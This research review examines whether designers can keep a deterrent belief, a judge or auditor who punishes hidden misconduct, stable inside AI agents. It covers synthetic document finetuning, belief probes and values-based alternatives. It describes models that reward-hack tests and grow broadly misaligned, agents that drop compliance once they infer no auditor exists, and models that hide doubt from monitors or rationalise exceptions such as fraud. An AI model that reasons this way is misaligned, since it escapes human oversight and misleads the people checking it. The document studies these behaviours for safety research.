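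Slocum and colleagues ran the test in reverse to check whether the SDF models had known the truth all along without saying so. When the search tool returned the false account to models with no implanted belief, those models moved towards the falsehood about as far as the SDF models had moved towards the truth. Models of this kind give great weight to whatever they read on an authoritative page, so the effect doesn't depend on a special ability to see through implants.

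An agent that manages files and reads documentation may come across a clear statement that no auditor exists, and J could then stop influencing the agent's behavior during that task, whatever the reason. Slocum and colleagues conclude that developers who deploy such models should keep them from encountering detailed contrary evidence, especially when they work as autonomous agents. Designers want J for these autonomous agents, which are also the hardest to shield from such evidence.

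In the search test, unlike the earlier calculation, one page stated the answer. A model might abandon an implanted belief after reading such a page, yet never draw the right conclusion from 180 log entries about misdeeds that went unpunished, because no entry states it.

### Reading the belief inside the model

The tests of internal representation use linear probes. A language model turns each statement it processes into long lists of numbers, and a probe is a simple classifier that uses a pattern in those numbers to separate true statements from false ones. Slocum and colleagues trained probes on ordinary facts and then applied them to the implanted claims. For most claims, the probes classified the falsehood as true and the real fact as false. But they did the same for claims that appeared only in a prompt, and those beliefs collapsed under pressure, so passing this test is weak evidence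 that a belief is robust.

In a stricter test, the researchers used what they call adversarial probes. They implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in Llama 3.1 8B and left 20 other topics untouched. They trained each probe on 59 of the 60 topics and tested it on the remaining one. Because some implanted claims were true, a probe could not succeed merely by recognising synthetic training. The probes identified most of the implanted falsehoods, but failed on all the events dated after the model's training data ended and on three of the five earlier events.

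So most implanted falsehoods leave a detectable trace, even in models that assert them with confidence. Slocum and colleagues warn that this doesn't prove disbelief, because the probe may be picking up the surprised tone of the documents. They also say that a sufficiently intelligent model could use the same trace to infer that a belief may be false. Finding the trace with a probe doesn't show that the model can find it too, but it does show that the network contains the information an agent would need to make that inference.

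### What happens to neighbouring beliefs

The flat-earth argument depends on the links between a false belief and other facts. An experiment with two smaller models, Llama 3 with 3 billion and 8 billion weights, tested how SDF affects a model's beliefs about those other facts. The experimenter implanted three egregious falsehoods: bad instructions for baking cakes, the discovery of a new dwarf planet in 2024, and a claim that the results of arithmetic depend on location. The experimenter then used probes to estimate the probability each model assigned to the false claim itself, to statements that should become more likely if it were true, and to unrelated statements.

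In the smaller model, related beliefs moved in the expected direction for all three falsehoods. For the cake instructions, credence in the claim rose by 0.53 and average credence in related statements rose by 0.27. But unrelated beliefs also shifted, though they should not have. In the larger model, unrelated beliefs shifted less, but related beliefs also hardly changed for two of the three falsehoods. For the cake instructions, credence in the claim rose by 0.38, while average credence in related statements fell by 0.02.

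If this pattern held for larger models and for J, it would support Yudkowsky and Soares. The model would believe in the auditor but still hold many older beliefs that fit a world without one, and any of these could lead it to doubt the new belief. The evidence is weak, since each set contained only 20 statements and the models were small. It also seems to conflict with the results from Llama 3.3 70B, which applied implanted claims to questions several steps away. But the two experiments measured different things, and a model might use a claim when a task calls for it without having adjusted everything else it believes.

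In the same experiment, extreme credences weren't especially stable. Related beliefs that had started near 0 or 1 moved more than those near 0.5, while unrelated statements showed no such trend. This is compatible with the finding of Slocum and colleagues that plausible claims are easier to implant, because they measured where beliefs ended up rather than how far they moved. A belief that starts at 0.05 can rise a long way and still finish below one that started at 0.6. For J, the instability of extreme credences suggests that installing the belief with 99% credence might not protect it if later training data assumed the opposite.

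### Beliefs supplied in the prompt

SDF requires a new round of training for each belief. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to train one model that would believe anything placed between special tags in its prompt. They generated about 10,000 false claims across 31 subjects and wrote documents that treated each claim as true. During training, they put the relevant claim between the tags before each document. They then tested the model on claims that were not in its training data.

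Their *belief rate* is the share of answers that follow the false claim without mentioning the prompt as its source. On simple questions, it rose from 0.09 in the original model to 0.65 after training on 100 claims, and to 0.86 after 10,000. From 100 to 10,000 claims, each tenfold increase added about 0.1.

The low starting figure partly reflects how strict the measure is. In a smaller test, the original model followed the tagged claim in 30% of its answers, but only 8% of its answers did so without citing the prompt. Part of the improvement could therefore come from the model no longer citing the prompt. Sutradhar and Roger also looked for unstated doubt by checking the model's internal activity for traces of words such as "false" and "wrong" as it answered. The original model showed many more of these traces when it read a false claim than when it read a true one. After training, the model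 showed about as few for false claims as for true ones.

When a user asked whether the model was sure of a claim and then twice insisted that reliable sources contradicted it, the model abandoned the claim more often than models that had learned it through SDF. Claims about events after the end of the model's training data were also harder to implant this way, although they are the easiest to implant with SDF. The model had no knowledge of its own about these events and tended to attribute the claims to the prompt. Training that penalised any mention of the prompt raised the belief rate, but it could have done so by teaching the model to hide where the claims came from.

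Sutradhar and Roger do not claim that a model believes implanted facts about its own situation, such as whether someone is testing it. For these facts they measured only whether behaviour changed, which could mean that the model believed the statement or was going along with what it had read. In early trials with scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave, the tags did not clearly work better than an ordinary prompt. J is also a claim about the model's own situation, so the evidence from facts about cakes and elections may apply to it less well than the headline rates suggest.

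In contrast to the size results above, they also think more capable models may be harder to convince, because such models may have stronger prior beliefs and be better at noticing when a supplied claim conflicts with what they know. Their experiments used models with 7 billion to 27 billion weights and don't settle the question. SDF changes a model's weights, whereas they ask the model to accept a claim on the spot, so both expectations could turn out to be right.

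### An implanted belief meets later training

Developers usually continue to train a model after installing a belief, and for J the evidence on this later training is less encouraging. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) asked whether an implanted belief could control what a model learns from later training. They used a known problem. Models that learn to cheat on programming tasks, for example by making a test program exit before it checks anything, sometimes become worse in unrelated ways, such as helping people cause harm or resisting oversight. Telling the model during training that cheating is acceptable in this case largely prevents the wider damage. The model seems to learn that it is following instructions, rather than that it is the kind of system that cheats.

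Jose and Stastny tried to get the same protection from a belief. They wrote roughly 56,000 documents, or some 200 million tokens, that presented cheating as a useful way for developers to find flaws in their tests. After training on these, Llama 3.3 70B described cheating favourably under questioning, in debate and when judging its own cheating, so the implant had worked by the usual tests of belief depth. They then trained the model with rewards on 103 programming problems whose tests were wrong, until it cheated nearly every time.

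The implanted belief did not reduce bad behaviour. On a combined score for bad behaviour, from 0 to 1, the four training runs with the belief ended between 0.37 and 0.55, while five runs without it ended between 0.25 and 0.36. Some of this difference existed before the programming tasks, because the documents had made the model behave worse in one of the tests, but a gap remained when the researchers left that test out. Models given the simple instruction instead of the implanted belief stayed about as well behaved as those that had never learned to cheat.

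In a second experiment, the researchers wrote about 19,000 documents that described cheating models as inclined to judge acts by their consequences, a link the original model didn't already make. After learning to cheat, the model that had read these documents gave such judgments much more often. Jose and Stastny conclude that SDF can add a new association that shapes later learning, but doesn't easily override an old one at this scale. The model's original training text presumably linked cheating with bad character, and 200 million tokens are few compared with the hundreds of billions or trillions in that text.

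J could resemble either case. "A judge punishes hidden sabotage" might be a new link that nothing in the model opposes. But ordinary text also contains many people who do wrong in secret and get away with it, so J has to override the lesson that unseen acts usually go unpunished. If J is more like the first experiment, a model could talk convincingly about the judge and still behave, after further training, as though no judge existed. Jose and Stastny tested only one model in one environment, and they note that cheating may be an unusual concept because models associate it so strongly with other kinds of misconduct.

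J would reduce the agent's reward whenever it ruled out a profitable shortcut, so training would work against the belief. Their experiment lacked this pressure, because a model that thinks cheating is acceptable loses no reward when training rewards cheating. In fact, the model with that belief learned to cheat sooner. Their result shows that a belief can fail to guide later learning even when training does not work against it.

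### From cakes to judges

The other large gap is between single claims and whole doctrines. Slocum and colleagues studied isolated facts and say that uses in AI safety may require connected systems of belief or beliefs about what is right. Two papers come somewhat closer to testing these. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* reports on models trained with liberal or conservative conversations. Their outlook shifted less on questions further from the training material, but the shift still affected a task involving gender bias. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing a full statement of how the models should behave, and this changed which values they took from identical later training. Connected text can therefore influence a model well beyond the questions it covers, but a political outlook and a code of conduct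 are both quite different from a cosmology that includes a judge.

Documents about the model itself can also affect what it does. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues found that documents discussing a tendency of Anthropic's model Claude to cheat for reward could make such cheating more or less common, even though they contained no examples of it. They call the work preliminary. It gives some reason to think that documents about a judge would change conduct, at least at first. But deterrence requires a model to expect consequences, and a model may cheat more because it has read that models like it cheat, without expecting any consequences.

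The existing measures also don't fit J very well. They count how often a model's answers agree with a false claim, but an agent that denied the judge's existence in every conversation might still comply if its credence stayed just above the threshold, and an agent that professed the belief whenever asked might give it no weight when choosing what to do. To tell these agents apart, researchers would have to offer them forbidden acts of different value and see which they declined.

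They could do this with the imaginary auditor by implanting the belief in models of several sizes, then letting each model work for a long time among logs containing 0, 50 or 180 unpunished violations. If larger models stopped complying after fewer violations, that would directly support premise 3. In a second version, the judge would pass sentence only after the agent's last observation, which would make the logs irrelevant. If compliance still declined with longer reflection, the cause would have to be something like simplicity, provenance or rival judges. A third version would reward the forbidden shortcuts during further training and measure whether the belief disappeared or merely stopped affecting the model's behavior. Habdank's proposed comparison of nine models could include all three versions, which would supply the new evidence that his robustness test leaves out.

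## Making a belief resist revision, and what that costs

In the debate tests, some models explained away facts that contradicted their implanted claims. Designers who expect J to erode could deliberately try to make it resist contrary evidence in the same way. They could fix the agent's credence in J at exactly 1, give the agent extra claims that explain away contrary evidence, teach it to distrust anyone who denies the judge, or penalise it in training for expressing doubt. Each of these would protect J to some degree. But an agent that can't revise J when the evidence goes against it has to revise some other belief instead, or keep making the same mistake.

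### A credence of exactly one

Bayes' theorem gives the credence in J after an observation O as

P(J given O) = P(O given J) × P(J) / P(O),

where P(O) is P(O given J) × P(J) plus P(O given not-J) × P(not-J). If P(J) is 1, then P(not-J) is 0 and P(O) is simply P(O given J), so the credence after the observation is 1 again. This holds for every observation that J allows. If J rules the observation out completely, the formula divides zero by zero and gives no answer.

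The statistician Dennis Lindley advised people never to be completely certain of anything that could turn out to be false. He called this Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell, who in 1650 begged the Church of Scotland to consider that it might be mistaken. Lindley's example in *Making Decisions* is the claim that the Moon is made of green cheese. He would give it a probability of perhaps one in a million, because if he gave it zero, even astronauts returning with samples of the cheese would not change his mind.

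Designers of J want an agent whose mind doesn't change, but certainty also affects the agent's other decisions. Suppose someone offers it a bet that pays one cent if investigators find an automatic auditor and costs its company's whole budget if they find none. If the agent is certain that the auditor exists and that investigators would find it, it expects to gain a cent, so it accepts. Anyone who learned about the installed belief could exploit the agent this way.

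It's also hard to install certainty in a language model. The formula that turns a model's internal scores into probabilities never gives exactly 0 or 1, and later training can change any probability, however extreme.

Even true certainty would protect J only from evidence that the agent handles by Bayes' theorem. The agent could still ask whether it was ever reasonable to be certain of J. That question is about its prior, and the theorem doesn't determine which priors are reasonable.

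### Blaming the sensors

Suppose the designers do fix the agent's belief in J at certainty, and this version of J has observable consequences. According to J, a judge sanctions misdeeds, and the agent will see the sanction 95% of the time if its sensors work and 50% of the time if they are faulty. The agent starts out assigning a 1% probability to its sensors being faulty. In fact, the sensors work perfectly and there is no judge.

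The agent now learns of a misdeed and sees no sanction. This has a probability of 0.05 if the sensors work and 0.50 if they are faulty, so each such case multiplies the odds of a fault by 10. Those odds start at 1 to 99 and rise to 10 to 99 after one case, 100 to 99 after two and 1,000 to 99 after three.

An agent that starts with a credence of 99% in J reacts very differently from one that starts with 100%. The table compares the two, assuming that no sensor, working or faulty, would show a sanction if there were no judge.

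| Cases with no sanction | Certain of J: credence that sensors are faulty | Starts 99% sure of J: credence in J | Starts 99% sure of J: credence that sensors are faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 99% | 1% |
| 1 | 9% | 84% | 8% |
| 2 | 50% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | 91% | 12% | 12% |
| 4 | 99% | 6% | 7% |

The second agent also suspects its sensors at first. But after the second case, the absence of a judge becomes the better explanation, and the agent starts to trust its sensors again. The first agent can't consider that explanation, so it can only account for the surprising results by revising its belief about its sensors.

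An agent needs its sensors for other things, such as detecting gas leaks. Suppose a working sensor sounds the alarm in 99% of leaks and 1% of the time when there is no leak, while a faulty one sounds it half the time either way. If the agent thinks there is a 1% chance that the sensor is faulty, an alarm multiplies the odds of a leak by about 66. After three unpunished misdeeds have raised that chance to 91%, an alarm multiplies the odds by only about 1.2, and the agent would have reason to ignore most alarms.

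Designers could also fix the agent's trust in its sensors, but then it might blame its logs, its memory or the people who reported the misdeeds. If they fixed all of these, it would have to attribute the missing sanctions to chance. Ten cases without a sanction would then have a probability of about one in ten trillion, and the agent would still expect a sanction next time with 95% confidence. That would at least confine the damage to its predictions about sanctions. But the designers would have to anticipate every other explanation the agent could think of, and a more capable agent can think of more of them.

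None of this happens if J describes a judge who acts only after the agent's last observation. Such a J predicts nothing about what the agent will observe, so the agent never has to explain an observation that conflicts with it. Certainty does the most damage when designers make the agent certain of a J that does predict observations.

### Explaining the evidence away

The second method lets the agent revise its confidence in the belief but adds a claim that explains why expected penalties don't appear. The designers might teach the agent that the auditor sometimes hides its penalties, for example by charging them to an account the agent can't see.

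A claim like this can protect a belief very effectively. Suppose the agent in the earlier calculation, whose credence in J fell to 1% after 180 unpunished misdeeds, also thinks there is a 10% chance that the auditor, if it exists, hides every penalty. Unpunished misdeeds are evidence against an auditor that punishes visibly, but not against one that hides its penalties. The odds of a hiding auditor against no auditor therefore stay at 9.9 to 1, and the agent's credence in J never falls below about 91%. If the agent put the chance of hiding at only one in a thousand, its credence would settle near 9%. That would still deter an agent with a threshold of 1%, provided that hidden penalties are as bad for it as visible ones.

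However, the J that survives is no longer the belief the designers installed, but a belief in an auditor that leaves no trace. This makes it unfalsifiable, so it faces the pressures from simplicity, provenance and rival judges instead. An agent might also notice that the claim about hiding serves only to protect J, and give that claim a much lower probability than the designers intended. If it gave the claim a probability of one in ten thousand, its credence in J would end up slightly below the 1% threshold.

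In *Immunizing Strategies and Epistemic Defense Mechanisms* (2011), the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Johan Braeckman distinguish between defences built into a human belief system and arguments that people bring in from outside to protect it. Psychoanalysis has a built-in defence. According to the theory, people resist painful truths about themselves, so a follower can treat a critic's disagreement as resistance, and therefore as support for the theory.

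Designers can't write a defence in advance for every piece of evidence, so the agent would have to invent some of its own. Language models already do this. Sutradhar and Roger told one of their models that Bill Gates founded Apple in Seattle in 1995, then asked why Apple's own history places its founding in Cupertino in 1976. The model replied that a branding campaign in 2006 had confused people. Another model, told that Microsoft began in Seattle in 1978, dismissed records of a 1975 office in Albuquerque as an "early operations presence".

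This skill could also work against the designers. J has to include what the judge punishes as well as the claim that the judge exists. An agent that is good at inventing explanations could keep believing in the judge but decide that the judge makes an exception for the act the agent wants to commit. It might reason, for example, that a judge who cares about people would forgive a fraud that pays for a hospital. Its credence in J would then be as high as before, but J would no longer deter that act.

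### Distrusting the sources

In experiments by Slocum and colleagues, implanted beliefs weakened most when a search tool returned a detailed account of the truth. Designers could respond by teaching the agent to distrust any source that denies that the judge exists.

If the agent judges sources by their record, this distrust will affect everything else they tell it. Suppose it is certain of J and reads a technical manual that says no auditor exists. It starts 95% sure that the manual is careful, and thinks that careful manuals get 1% of such statements wrong while careless ones get half wrong. After that one statement, it will be 72% sure that the manual is careless. It will then have less reason to follow the manual's instructions for backing up a database, even though those instructions may be good.

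Designers could instead train the agent to reject only statements about the judge and to believe the same source on everything else. This keeps the manual useful, but it fails if the evidence doesn't mention the judge. A list of every program running on the company's computers can show that none of them is an auditor, even if the word "auditor" never appears. To keep its belief, the agent would have to distrust the list too.

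An agent trained this way would also reject corrections from its designers. If they found that J forbids something harmless, or that the agent has misunderstood what the judge wants, the agent would have learned to treat their explanation as an attack on the belief. If they made an exception for messages from an approved authority, anyone who could forge such a message could redirect the agent.

A model might also come to distrust its designers without anyone training it to. A forum post, *Alignment pretraining could backfire*, speculates that models will recognise documents written to shape their character, because nothing else in their training text refers to those documents. A model that noticed this might develop a paranoid persona that deeply mistrusts its creators. Current models show little sign of this, since even open warnings in the training documents did little to weaken most implanted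 beliefs. But the post is about models that are much more aware of their own situation, which are also the models in which designers would most want J.

### Whether the damage spreads in people

The sensor example shows how damage can spread, but gives little indication of how far it usually does. Yudkowsky thinks it spreads a long way. In *Dark Side Epistemology*, he argues that someone who defends a falsehood must first deny the facts connected to it. General rules of reasoning also count against the falsehood, so a determined defender eventually has to deny those too. One of his examples is the saying that everyone has a right to their own opinion, which he suspects people use more often to protect a belief from the truth than to protect a truth. Other people then pick up the bad rules, although they have no stake in the original falsehood.

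If he is right, a self-sealing J would damage the agent's reasoning about much more than auditors. An agent that learned to say "absence of evidence proves nothing" whenever it failed to find the judge could say the same when it failed to find a bug or a side effect of a drug.

But many people hold unfalsifiable religious beliefs and reason well about everything else. Georges Lemaître was a Catholic priest and one of the first physicists to propose that the universe is expanding from a dense early state. When Pope Pius XII suggested in 1951 that this theory supported the doctrine of creation, Lemaître was unhappy because he thought the physics had no bearing on religious questions. Because he kept the two apart, his faith didn't depend on new measurements, and he didn't have to use his physics to defend it.

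In *Religious credence is not factual belief* (2014), Neil Van Leeuwen offers an explanation of how people hold religious beliefs that resist revision. In his account, a factual belief guides a person in every setting, supports their other thinking and gives way to evidence. What he calls religious credence guides people mostly in religious settings, doesn't reliably support their other thinking and responds to special authorities more than to ordinary evidence. He draws on work by Rita Astuti and Paul Harris with the Vezo people of Madagascar. Villagers were more likely to say that some of a dead man's mental life continued when they heard about him in the context of his tomb and the rituals around it than when they heard a plain account of his death.

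Neil Levy disagrees in *Religious beliefs are factual beliefs* (2017). He argues that a belief's sensitivity to context doesn't correlate with whether its content is religious. Ordinary factual beliefs also fail to guide people when the setting doesn't bring them to mind, and people hold on to many of them despite contrary evidence. He concludes that we don't need a separate attitude to explain the religious cases.

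Neither account is encouraging for J. If Van Leeuwen is right, people protect religious beliefs by confining them to certain settings, but J has to work in settings where nothing reminds the agent of a judge. Deepak Malhotra (2010) found a similar dependence on setting in online charity auctions, where religious people responded more on Sundays than on other days to appeals to keep bidding. If Levy is right, J could be an ordinary belief that guides the agent everywhere, but then it would have no special protection from evidence.

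Human believers show that a person can hold an unfalsifiable belief without it ruining the rest of their reasoning. This counts against the most general form of Yudkowsky's argument. It gives less support to testable versions of J, since Lemaître avoided conflict by not drawing predictions about physics from his faith.

### Measured damage in language models

Researchers first measured the side effects of installing beliefs with model editing, the family of techniques that includes AlphaEdit. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, tested whether editing a fact also updated the facts that follow from it. For instance, an edit that gives someone a new mother should usually change who their siblings are. The editing methods they tested often failed to make these further changes. Gu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Model Editing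 Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models*, found that edits also made models worse at unrelated tasks, such as reasoning and answering questions, which they attributed to edits changing the weights too much.

Training on false text has similar problems. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025), in *Layer of Truth*, further trained language models on plausible misinformation. When at least half of the training items were false, more than 55% of the models' answers changed from the correct fact to the false one. Overall performance did not fall, but the false beliefs spread to questions outside the training data.

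A newer test measures damage to a model's general sense of what exists. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (*Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, 2026) ask a model questions such as "Is Tavoxidine real or fictional? It is" and compare the probabilities it gives to "real" and "fictional" as the next word. They ask about real things such as penicillin, famous fictions such as the Millennium Falcon, and names they made up, such as Tavoxidine. *Separation* is the model's average credence that the real things are real minus its average credence that the others are. A score of 1 means the model tells them apart perfectly, and 0 means it can't at all. They call a loss of separation "reality drift".

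Sutradhar and Roger used a version of this test on their own models, with 24 invented names and 24 real things of the same types. For comparison, they also trained 25 models with ordinary SDF, each on a single false fact.

| Model | Separation of real from invented things | Credence that invented things are real | Credence that real things are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.938 | 0.008 | 0.946 |
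| Single-fact SDF, average of 25 models | 0.620 | 0.343 | 0.963 |
| One model trained to believe facts in its prompt | 0.842 | 0.116 | 0.958 |

The single-fact models became much more likely to believe in things that don't exist, even things unrelated to the implanted fact, but they didn't start to doubt real things. The damage was smaller for famous fictions, where separation fell only from 0.992 to 0.925. An agent with this damage would be easier to fool with, for example, an invoice from an invented supplier.

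All of these models scored about as well as the original on MMLU, GPQA and GSM8K, which test general knowledge, graduate-level science and school mathematics. Developers who relied on these benchmarks would have concluded that SDF had done no harm, but installing a belief can evidently make a model's beliefs about the world less reliable without lowering its scores.

Nutter and colleagues found wider damage when they implanted five false claims in Qwen3-14B with ordinary SDF. Separation fell from 0.873 to 0.674, and the average score on tests of knowledge, science, instruction following and tool use fell from 78.9 to 63.6. The partial overlap between these tests and those of Sutradhar and Roger, who didn't test instruction following or tool use, may explain some of the difference.

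The model's preferences also became less definite. Nutter and colleagues asked it to choose between pairs drawn from 500 items and measured how far its choices were from a coin toss. On average, the original model chose its preferred item about 83% of the time, compared with about 65% after SDF. This matters for J because deterrence requires the agent to weigh gains against losses. An agent whose preferences are close to chance might believe in the judge and still commit the forbidden act.

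In *What happens when you train models on false facts*, the earlier experiment with two small Llama models, implanting falsehoods reduced the gap between the models' credence in plain truths and in plain falsehoods by 0.15 on average in the larger model and by 0.08 in the smaller one. Training the larger model on ordinary conversations left the gap about the same, but training on mathematics reduced it by 0.13. Some of the damage may therefore come from training on an unfamiliar kind of text rather than from the falsehoods themselves.

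### Keeping the damage local

Nutter and colleagues suspected that much of the harm comes from the order of training. Developers first train a model to predict text, then turn it into an assistant through *post-training*. Researchers usually apply SDF after that, which may disturb what post-training taught. Nutter and colleagues instead applied SDF to the model from before post-training, then added the resulting changes to the finished assistant, a method they call grafting.

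For the five false claims, grafting reduced separation only to 0.805 and left the average test score almost unchanged at 78.1. The grafted beliefs were somewhat weaker, at 82 out of 100 against 93 for ordinary SDF. To check whether this explained the difference, Nutter and colleagues tested the ordinary SDF model from earlier in training, when its beliefs were about as strong as the grafted ones. It had already lost more separation than the grafted model, and its test score was 66.3.

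They also tried adding the documents at the proper stage, before post-training. These documents described an AI with a hidden concern for animal welfare and several related organisations, all invented. The resulting model firmly believed that the organisations existed, but its credence in unrelated made-up things was only five percentage points higher than that of a model that had never seen the documents. It scored 92% on GSM8K, while a model that got the same documents after post-training scored 3%. The experiment used far less post-training than a company would, so the result might not hold for a commercial model.

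These results are encouraging for anyone who wants to install J, because they show that most of the measured damage can be avoided even when the installed belief is false. But Nutter and colleagues measured the damage soon after training, before the models had encountered much evidence against their new beliefs. The damage in the sensor example comes later, when an agent keeps seeing things in its work that J makes improbable, so a better order of training wouldn't prevent it.

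Grafting also didn't remove the tension between a belief's influence and its side effects. Nutter and colleagues report that models that express an installed behaviour more strongly are often damaged more. For example, putting a marker in front of every training document greatly reduced reality drift but also made the model show the intended behaviour less. Engineers who use SDF meet the same problem. A model will often state an implanted fact correctly when asked but fail to use it in the task where it matters. Leaving out the marker and the ordinary web pages makes the fact come up more readily, but in unrelated conversations too. Some models also start to end their answers in gibberish. Of two open models, gpt-oss-120b did this in 2% to 10% of answers and Kimi K2.5 almost never did.

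J would probably need the kind of training that does more damage, because it has to work without a reminder.

Using a larger model doesn't clearly solve the problem either. When Nutter and colleagues installed hidden behaviours with ordinary SDF, Llama 3.3 70B lost more of its definite preferences than the much smaller Qwen3-14B. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with 284 billion weights, lost less than either, but they trained it only once and on only one of the behaviours.

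### Training against doubt

In the remaining method, which is the simplest, the designers penalise the agent whenever it expresses doubt about J and reward it whenever it speaks and acts as a believer would. This might strengthen the belief, or it might teach the agent to hide its doubts, and the designers would have trouble telling which had happened.

Suppose that a model that believes J expresses doubt in 1% of its answers, and a model that doesn't believe J expresses doubt in 60%. An answer without doubt is then about 2.5 times as probable from a model that believes J as from one that doesn't. Ten independent answers without doubt multiply the odds that the model believes J by about 8,600. Now suppose the designers penalise doubt until both kinds of model express it in only 1% of answers. An answer without doubt is then equally probable from either, so even ten thousand such answers would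 not change the odds that the model believes J.

Researchers rely on voiced doubt as a check. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), the experimenters worried that models might recognise implanted information as fictional and work out what the experiment was measuring. They had other language models scan the written reasoning in about 80,000 samples for this suspicion, then passed flagged samples to a stronger model and finally to human reviewers. If they had trained the models not to express suspicion, finding none in the reasoning would have been much weaker evidence that the models had none.

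Sutradhar and Roger ran into a version of this problem when they rewarded a model for acting on a claim without naming the prompt as its source. They weren't penalising doubt as such, but some of their failed attempts show how easily a model can earn this kind of reward without genuine belief. In one, the model learned to write almost no reasoning, and its measured belief rate rose to 1.0, so the score alone would have made it look fully convinced. In an earlier setup that required a minimum length of reasoning, 17% of the rewarded answers still didn't show genuine belief.

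Designers could look inside the model instead. In the version that Sutradhar and Roger kept, claims that set off more internal traces of words such as "false" and "wrong" were more likely to be given up when a user challenged the model. They had found no such relationship before the reward training. So some doubt apparently remained readable inside the model after it had become harder to see in the answers, and it helped predict which beliefs the model would give up.

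Internal measures also have weaknesses. Sturgeon, Africa and Black warn in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) that a truth probe may instead be detecting how coherent or likely a statement sounds. Checking the model's written reasoning doesn't avoid the difficulty, because, as Cooney, Africa and Irving point out in *Did you lie?* (2026), such reasoning is evidence of a hidden belief only where it faithfully reflects how the model reached its answer. Penalizing doubts in the reasoning creates an incentive for less faithful reasoning.

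Learning to hide something doesn't necessarily make a model worse at other tasks, so test scores may not reveal the concealment. Nutter and colleagues installed hidden behaviours in their models, then trained the models to conceal them. With ordinary SDF, Qwen3-14B's drop in capability test scores grew from 5.9 points before the concealment training to 9.1 after it, while Llama 3.3 70B's shrank from 6.1 points to 3.6.

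Training against doubt is therefore a poor defence against erosion. When an agent's credence in J falls gradually, a designer who can observe its doubts has time to restore the belief or add other controls. An agent that had learned never to voice doubt would give the same answers at a credence of 1% as at 99%. Designers could keep one measure, such as an internal probe, out of the training so that the agent is never rewarded for passing it. They would also have to avoid retraining the agent repeatedly until a version passed, because that would select for agents that pass without believing J as well as for agents that believe it.

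## Moving the content of the belief into the agent's values

All the defences above try to stop an agent from drawing a conclusion that its evidence supports. Designers could instead change what the agent wants, so that it behaves as a believer would even if it doubts that the judge exists. Its world model could then be accurate about everything, including the absence of a judge.

### How values can stand in for beliefs

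An investor who buys only bonds might overestimate the chance of losing money because he grew up during a financial crash. Or he might judge the chance correctly but be especially afraid of losses because the money is for his retirement. As *Utility functions and probabilities are entangled* points out, any action fits many combinations of belief and value.

This happens because an expected-value reasoner multiplies the two. Take a forbidden act that gains the agent G = 1 and, if J is true, also costs it L = 100. Compared with leaving the act alone, committing it is worth −99 if J is true and +1 if J is false. At credence p its expected value is

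−99p + (1 − p),

which is negative, so that the agent refrains, whenever p is above 0.01. To make the agent more cautious, designers could double the odds it gives to J. Apart from a constant that doesn't affect the choice, the expected value then becomes

2 × (−99p) + (1 − p).

Leaving p alone and doubling everything the agent stands to gain or lose in worlds where J is true would give the same formula. *Utility vs Probability* proves this for any event the AI can't affect. It recommends changing the utilities because false beliefs are dangerous and "may not be stable", which is the erosion argument in brief.

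The same fact makes it hard for decision theorists to infer people's beliefs from their choices. In the standard theory, someone whose preferences obey certain axioms has exactly one probability for each event. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1990), in *State-Dependent Utilities*, pointed out that this probability is unique only after someone has decided which outcomes are worth the same in every state of the world. Their example uses two currencies. In a version with simple figures, suppose a dollar will be worth either 100 or 150 yen tomorrow, and a trader doesn't care whether she receives a dollar in the first case or a dollar in the second. If a dollar is worth the same to her in both cases, she must think them equally likely. If a yen is worth the same to her in both cases, she must give the first a probability of 0.6, because the dollar she receives is worth 100 yen in the first case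 and 150 in the second. We can't tell from her choices among such bets which description is right.

Almost any probabilities will fit a person's choices if the value of each outcome can depend on the state of the world. The probabilities only have to rule out the same states as the original ones, with the utilities in each state rescaled to compensate. Designers can therefore leave the agent's credence in J unchanged and make it act as if it had the credence they want, by multiplying its utilities in each state by the ratio of the desired probability of that state to the actual one.

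Some freedom remains even in a theory that doesn't separate states from outcomes. In Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision*, an agent ranks claims about the world, including claims about its own acts, by how good it expects things to be if they are true. Bolker (1967), in *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability*, discussed when probabilities and utilities exist for such a ranking and how far the ranking determines them. Suppose one agent has a credence of 0.5 in J, and values J's truth at −10 and its falsity at +10. A second agent has a credence of 0.25 and values them at −20 and about +6.7. The credence multiplied by the value is the same for both agents, −5 for J and +5 for its denial. If V is the value the first agent gives to any claim and P is its credence in it, the second agent's figures are

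V′ = V / (1 + 0.05V) and P′ = P × (1 + 0.05V).

The two agents then rank every claim in the same order, as long as the first agent values nothing at −20 or below. So the ranking alone doesn't show how probable either agent thinks J is. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* notes that the probability becomes unique again under extra conditions, such as unbounded utilities or treating judgments about which of two claims is more probable as basic facts about the agent.

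### Giving extra weight to worlds with judgment

The simplest way to use this exchange is to multiply the agent's utilities by a fixed number, say 50, in every world where J is true. The agent then acts as though the odds on J were 50 times as high as it believes. At a credence of 0.001, it acts as if its credence were about 0.048 and does not commit the forbidden act. At 0.0001, it acts as if its credence were about 0.005, which is below the threshold of 0.01, so it commits the act.

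The weight lowers the threshold from 0.01 to about 0.0002, which delays erosion but doesn't stop it. In the earlier calculation, where each unpunished misdeed multiplied the odds on J by 0.95, the agent would need about 76 more cases before it stopped complying, which is few for an agent that reads thousands of logs. Raising the weight further would help only as much as raising the punishment by the same factor.

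The weight also affects the agent's other decisions. An agent with a credence of 0.001 in J should want odds of at least 999 to 1 before betting that J is true, but the weighted agent would accept about 20 to 1.

Designers could raise the weight as the agent's credence falls. But they would have to keep reading that credence from inside the agent, and a weight that always compensated exactly would make the agent act as if nothing it learned were evidence for or against J.

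### Counting only the worlds with judgment

Designers could go further and make the agent ignore worlds without judgment. It would rank each act by what it leads to if J is true. The forbidden act is then worth −99 and leaving it alone is worth 0, whatever p is. This *conditional agent* complies at any credence above zero, even one in a million.

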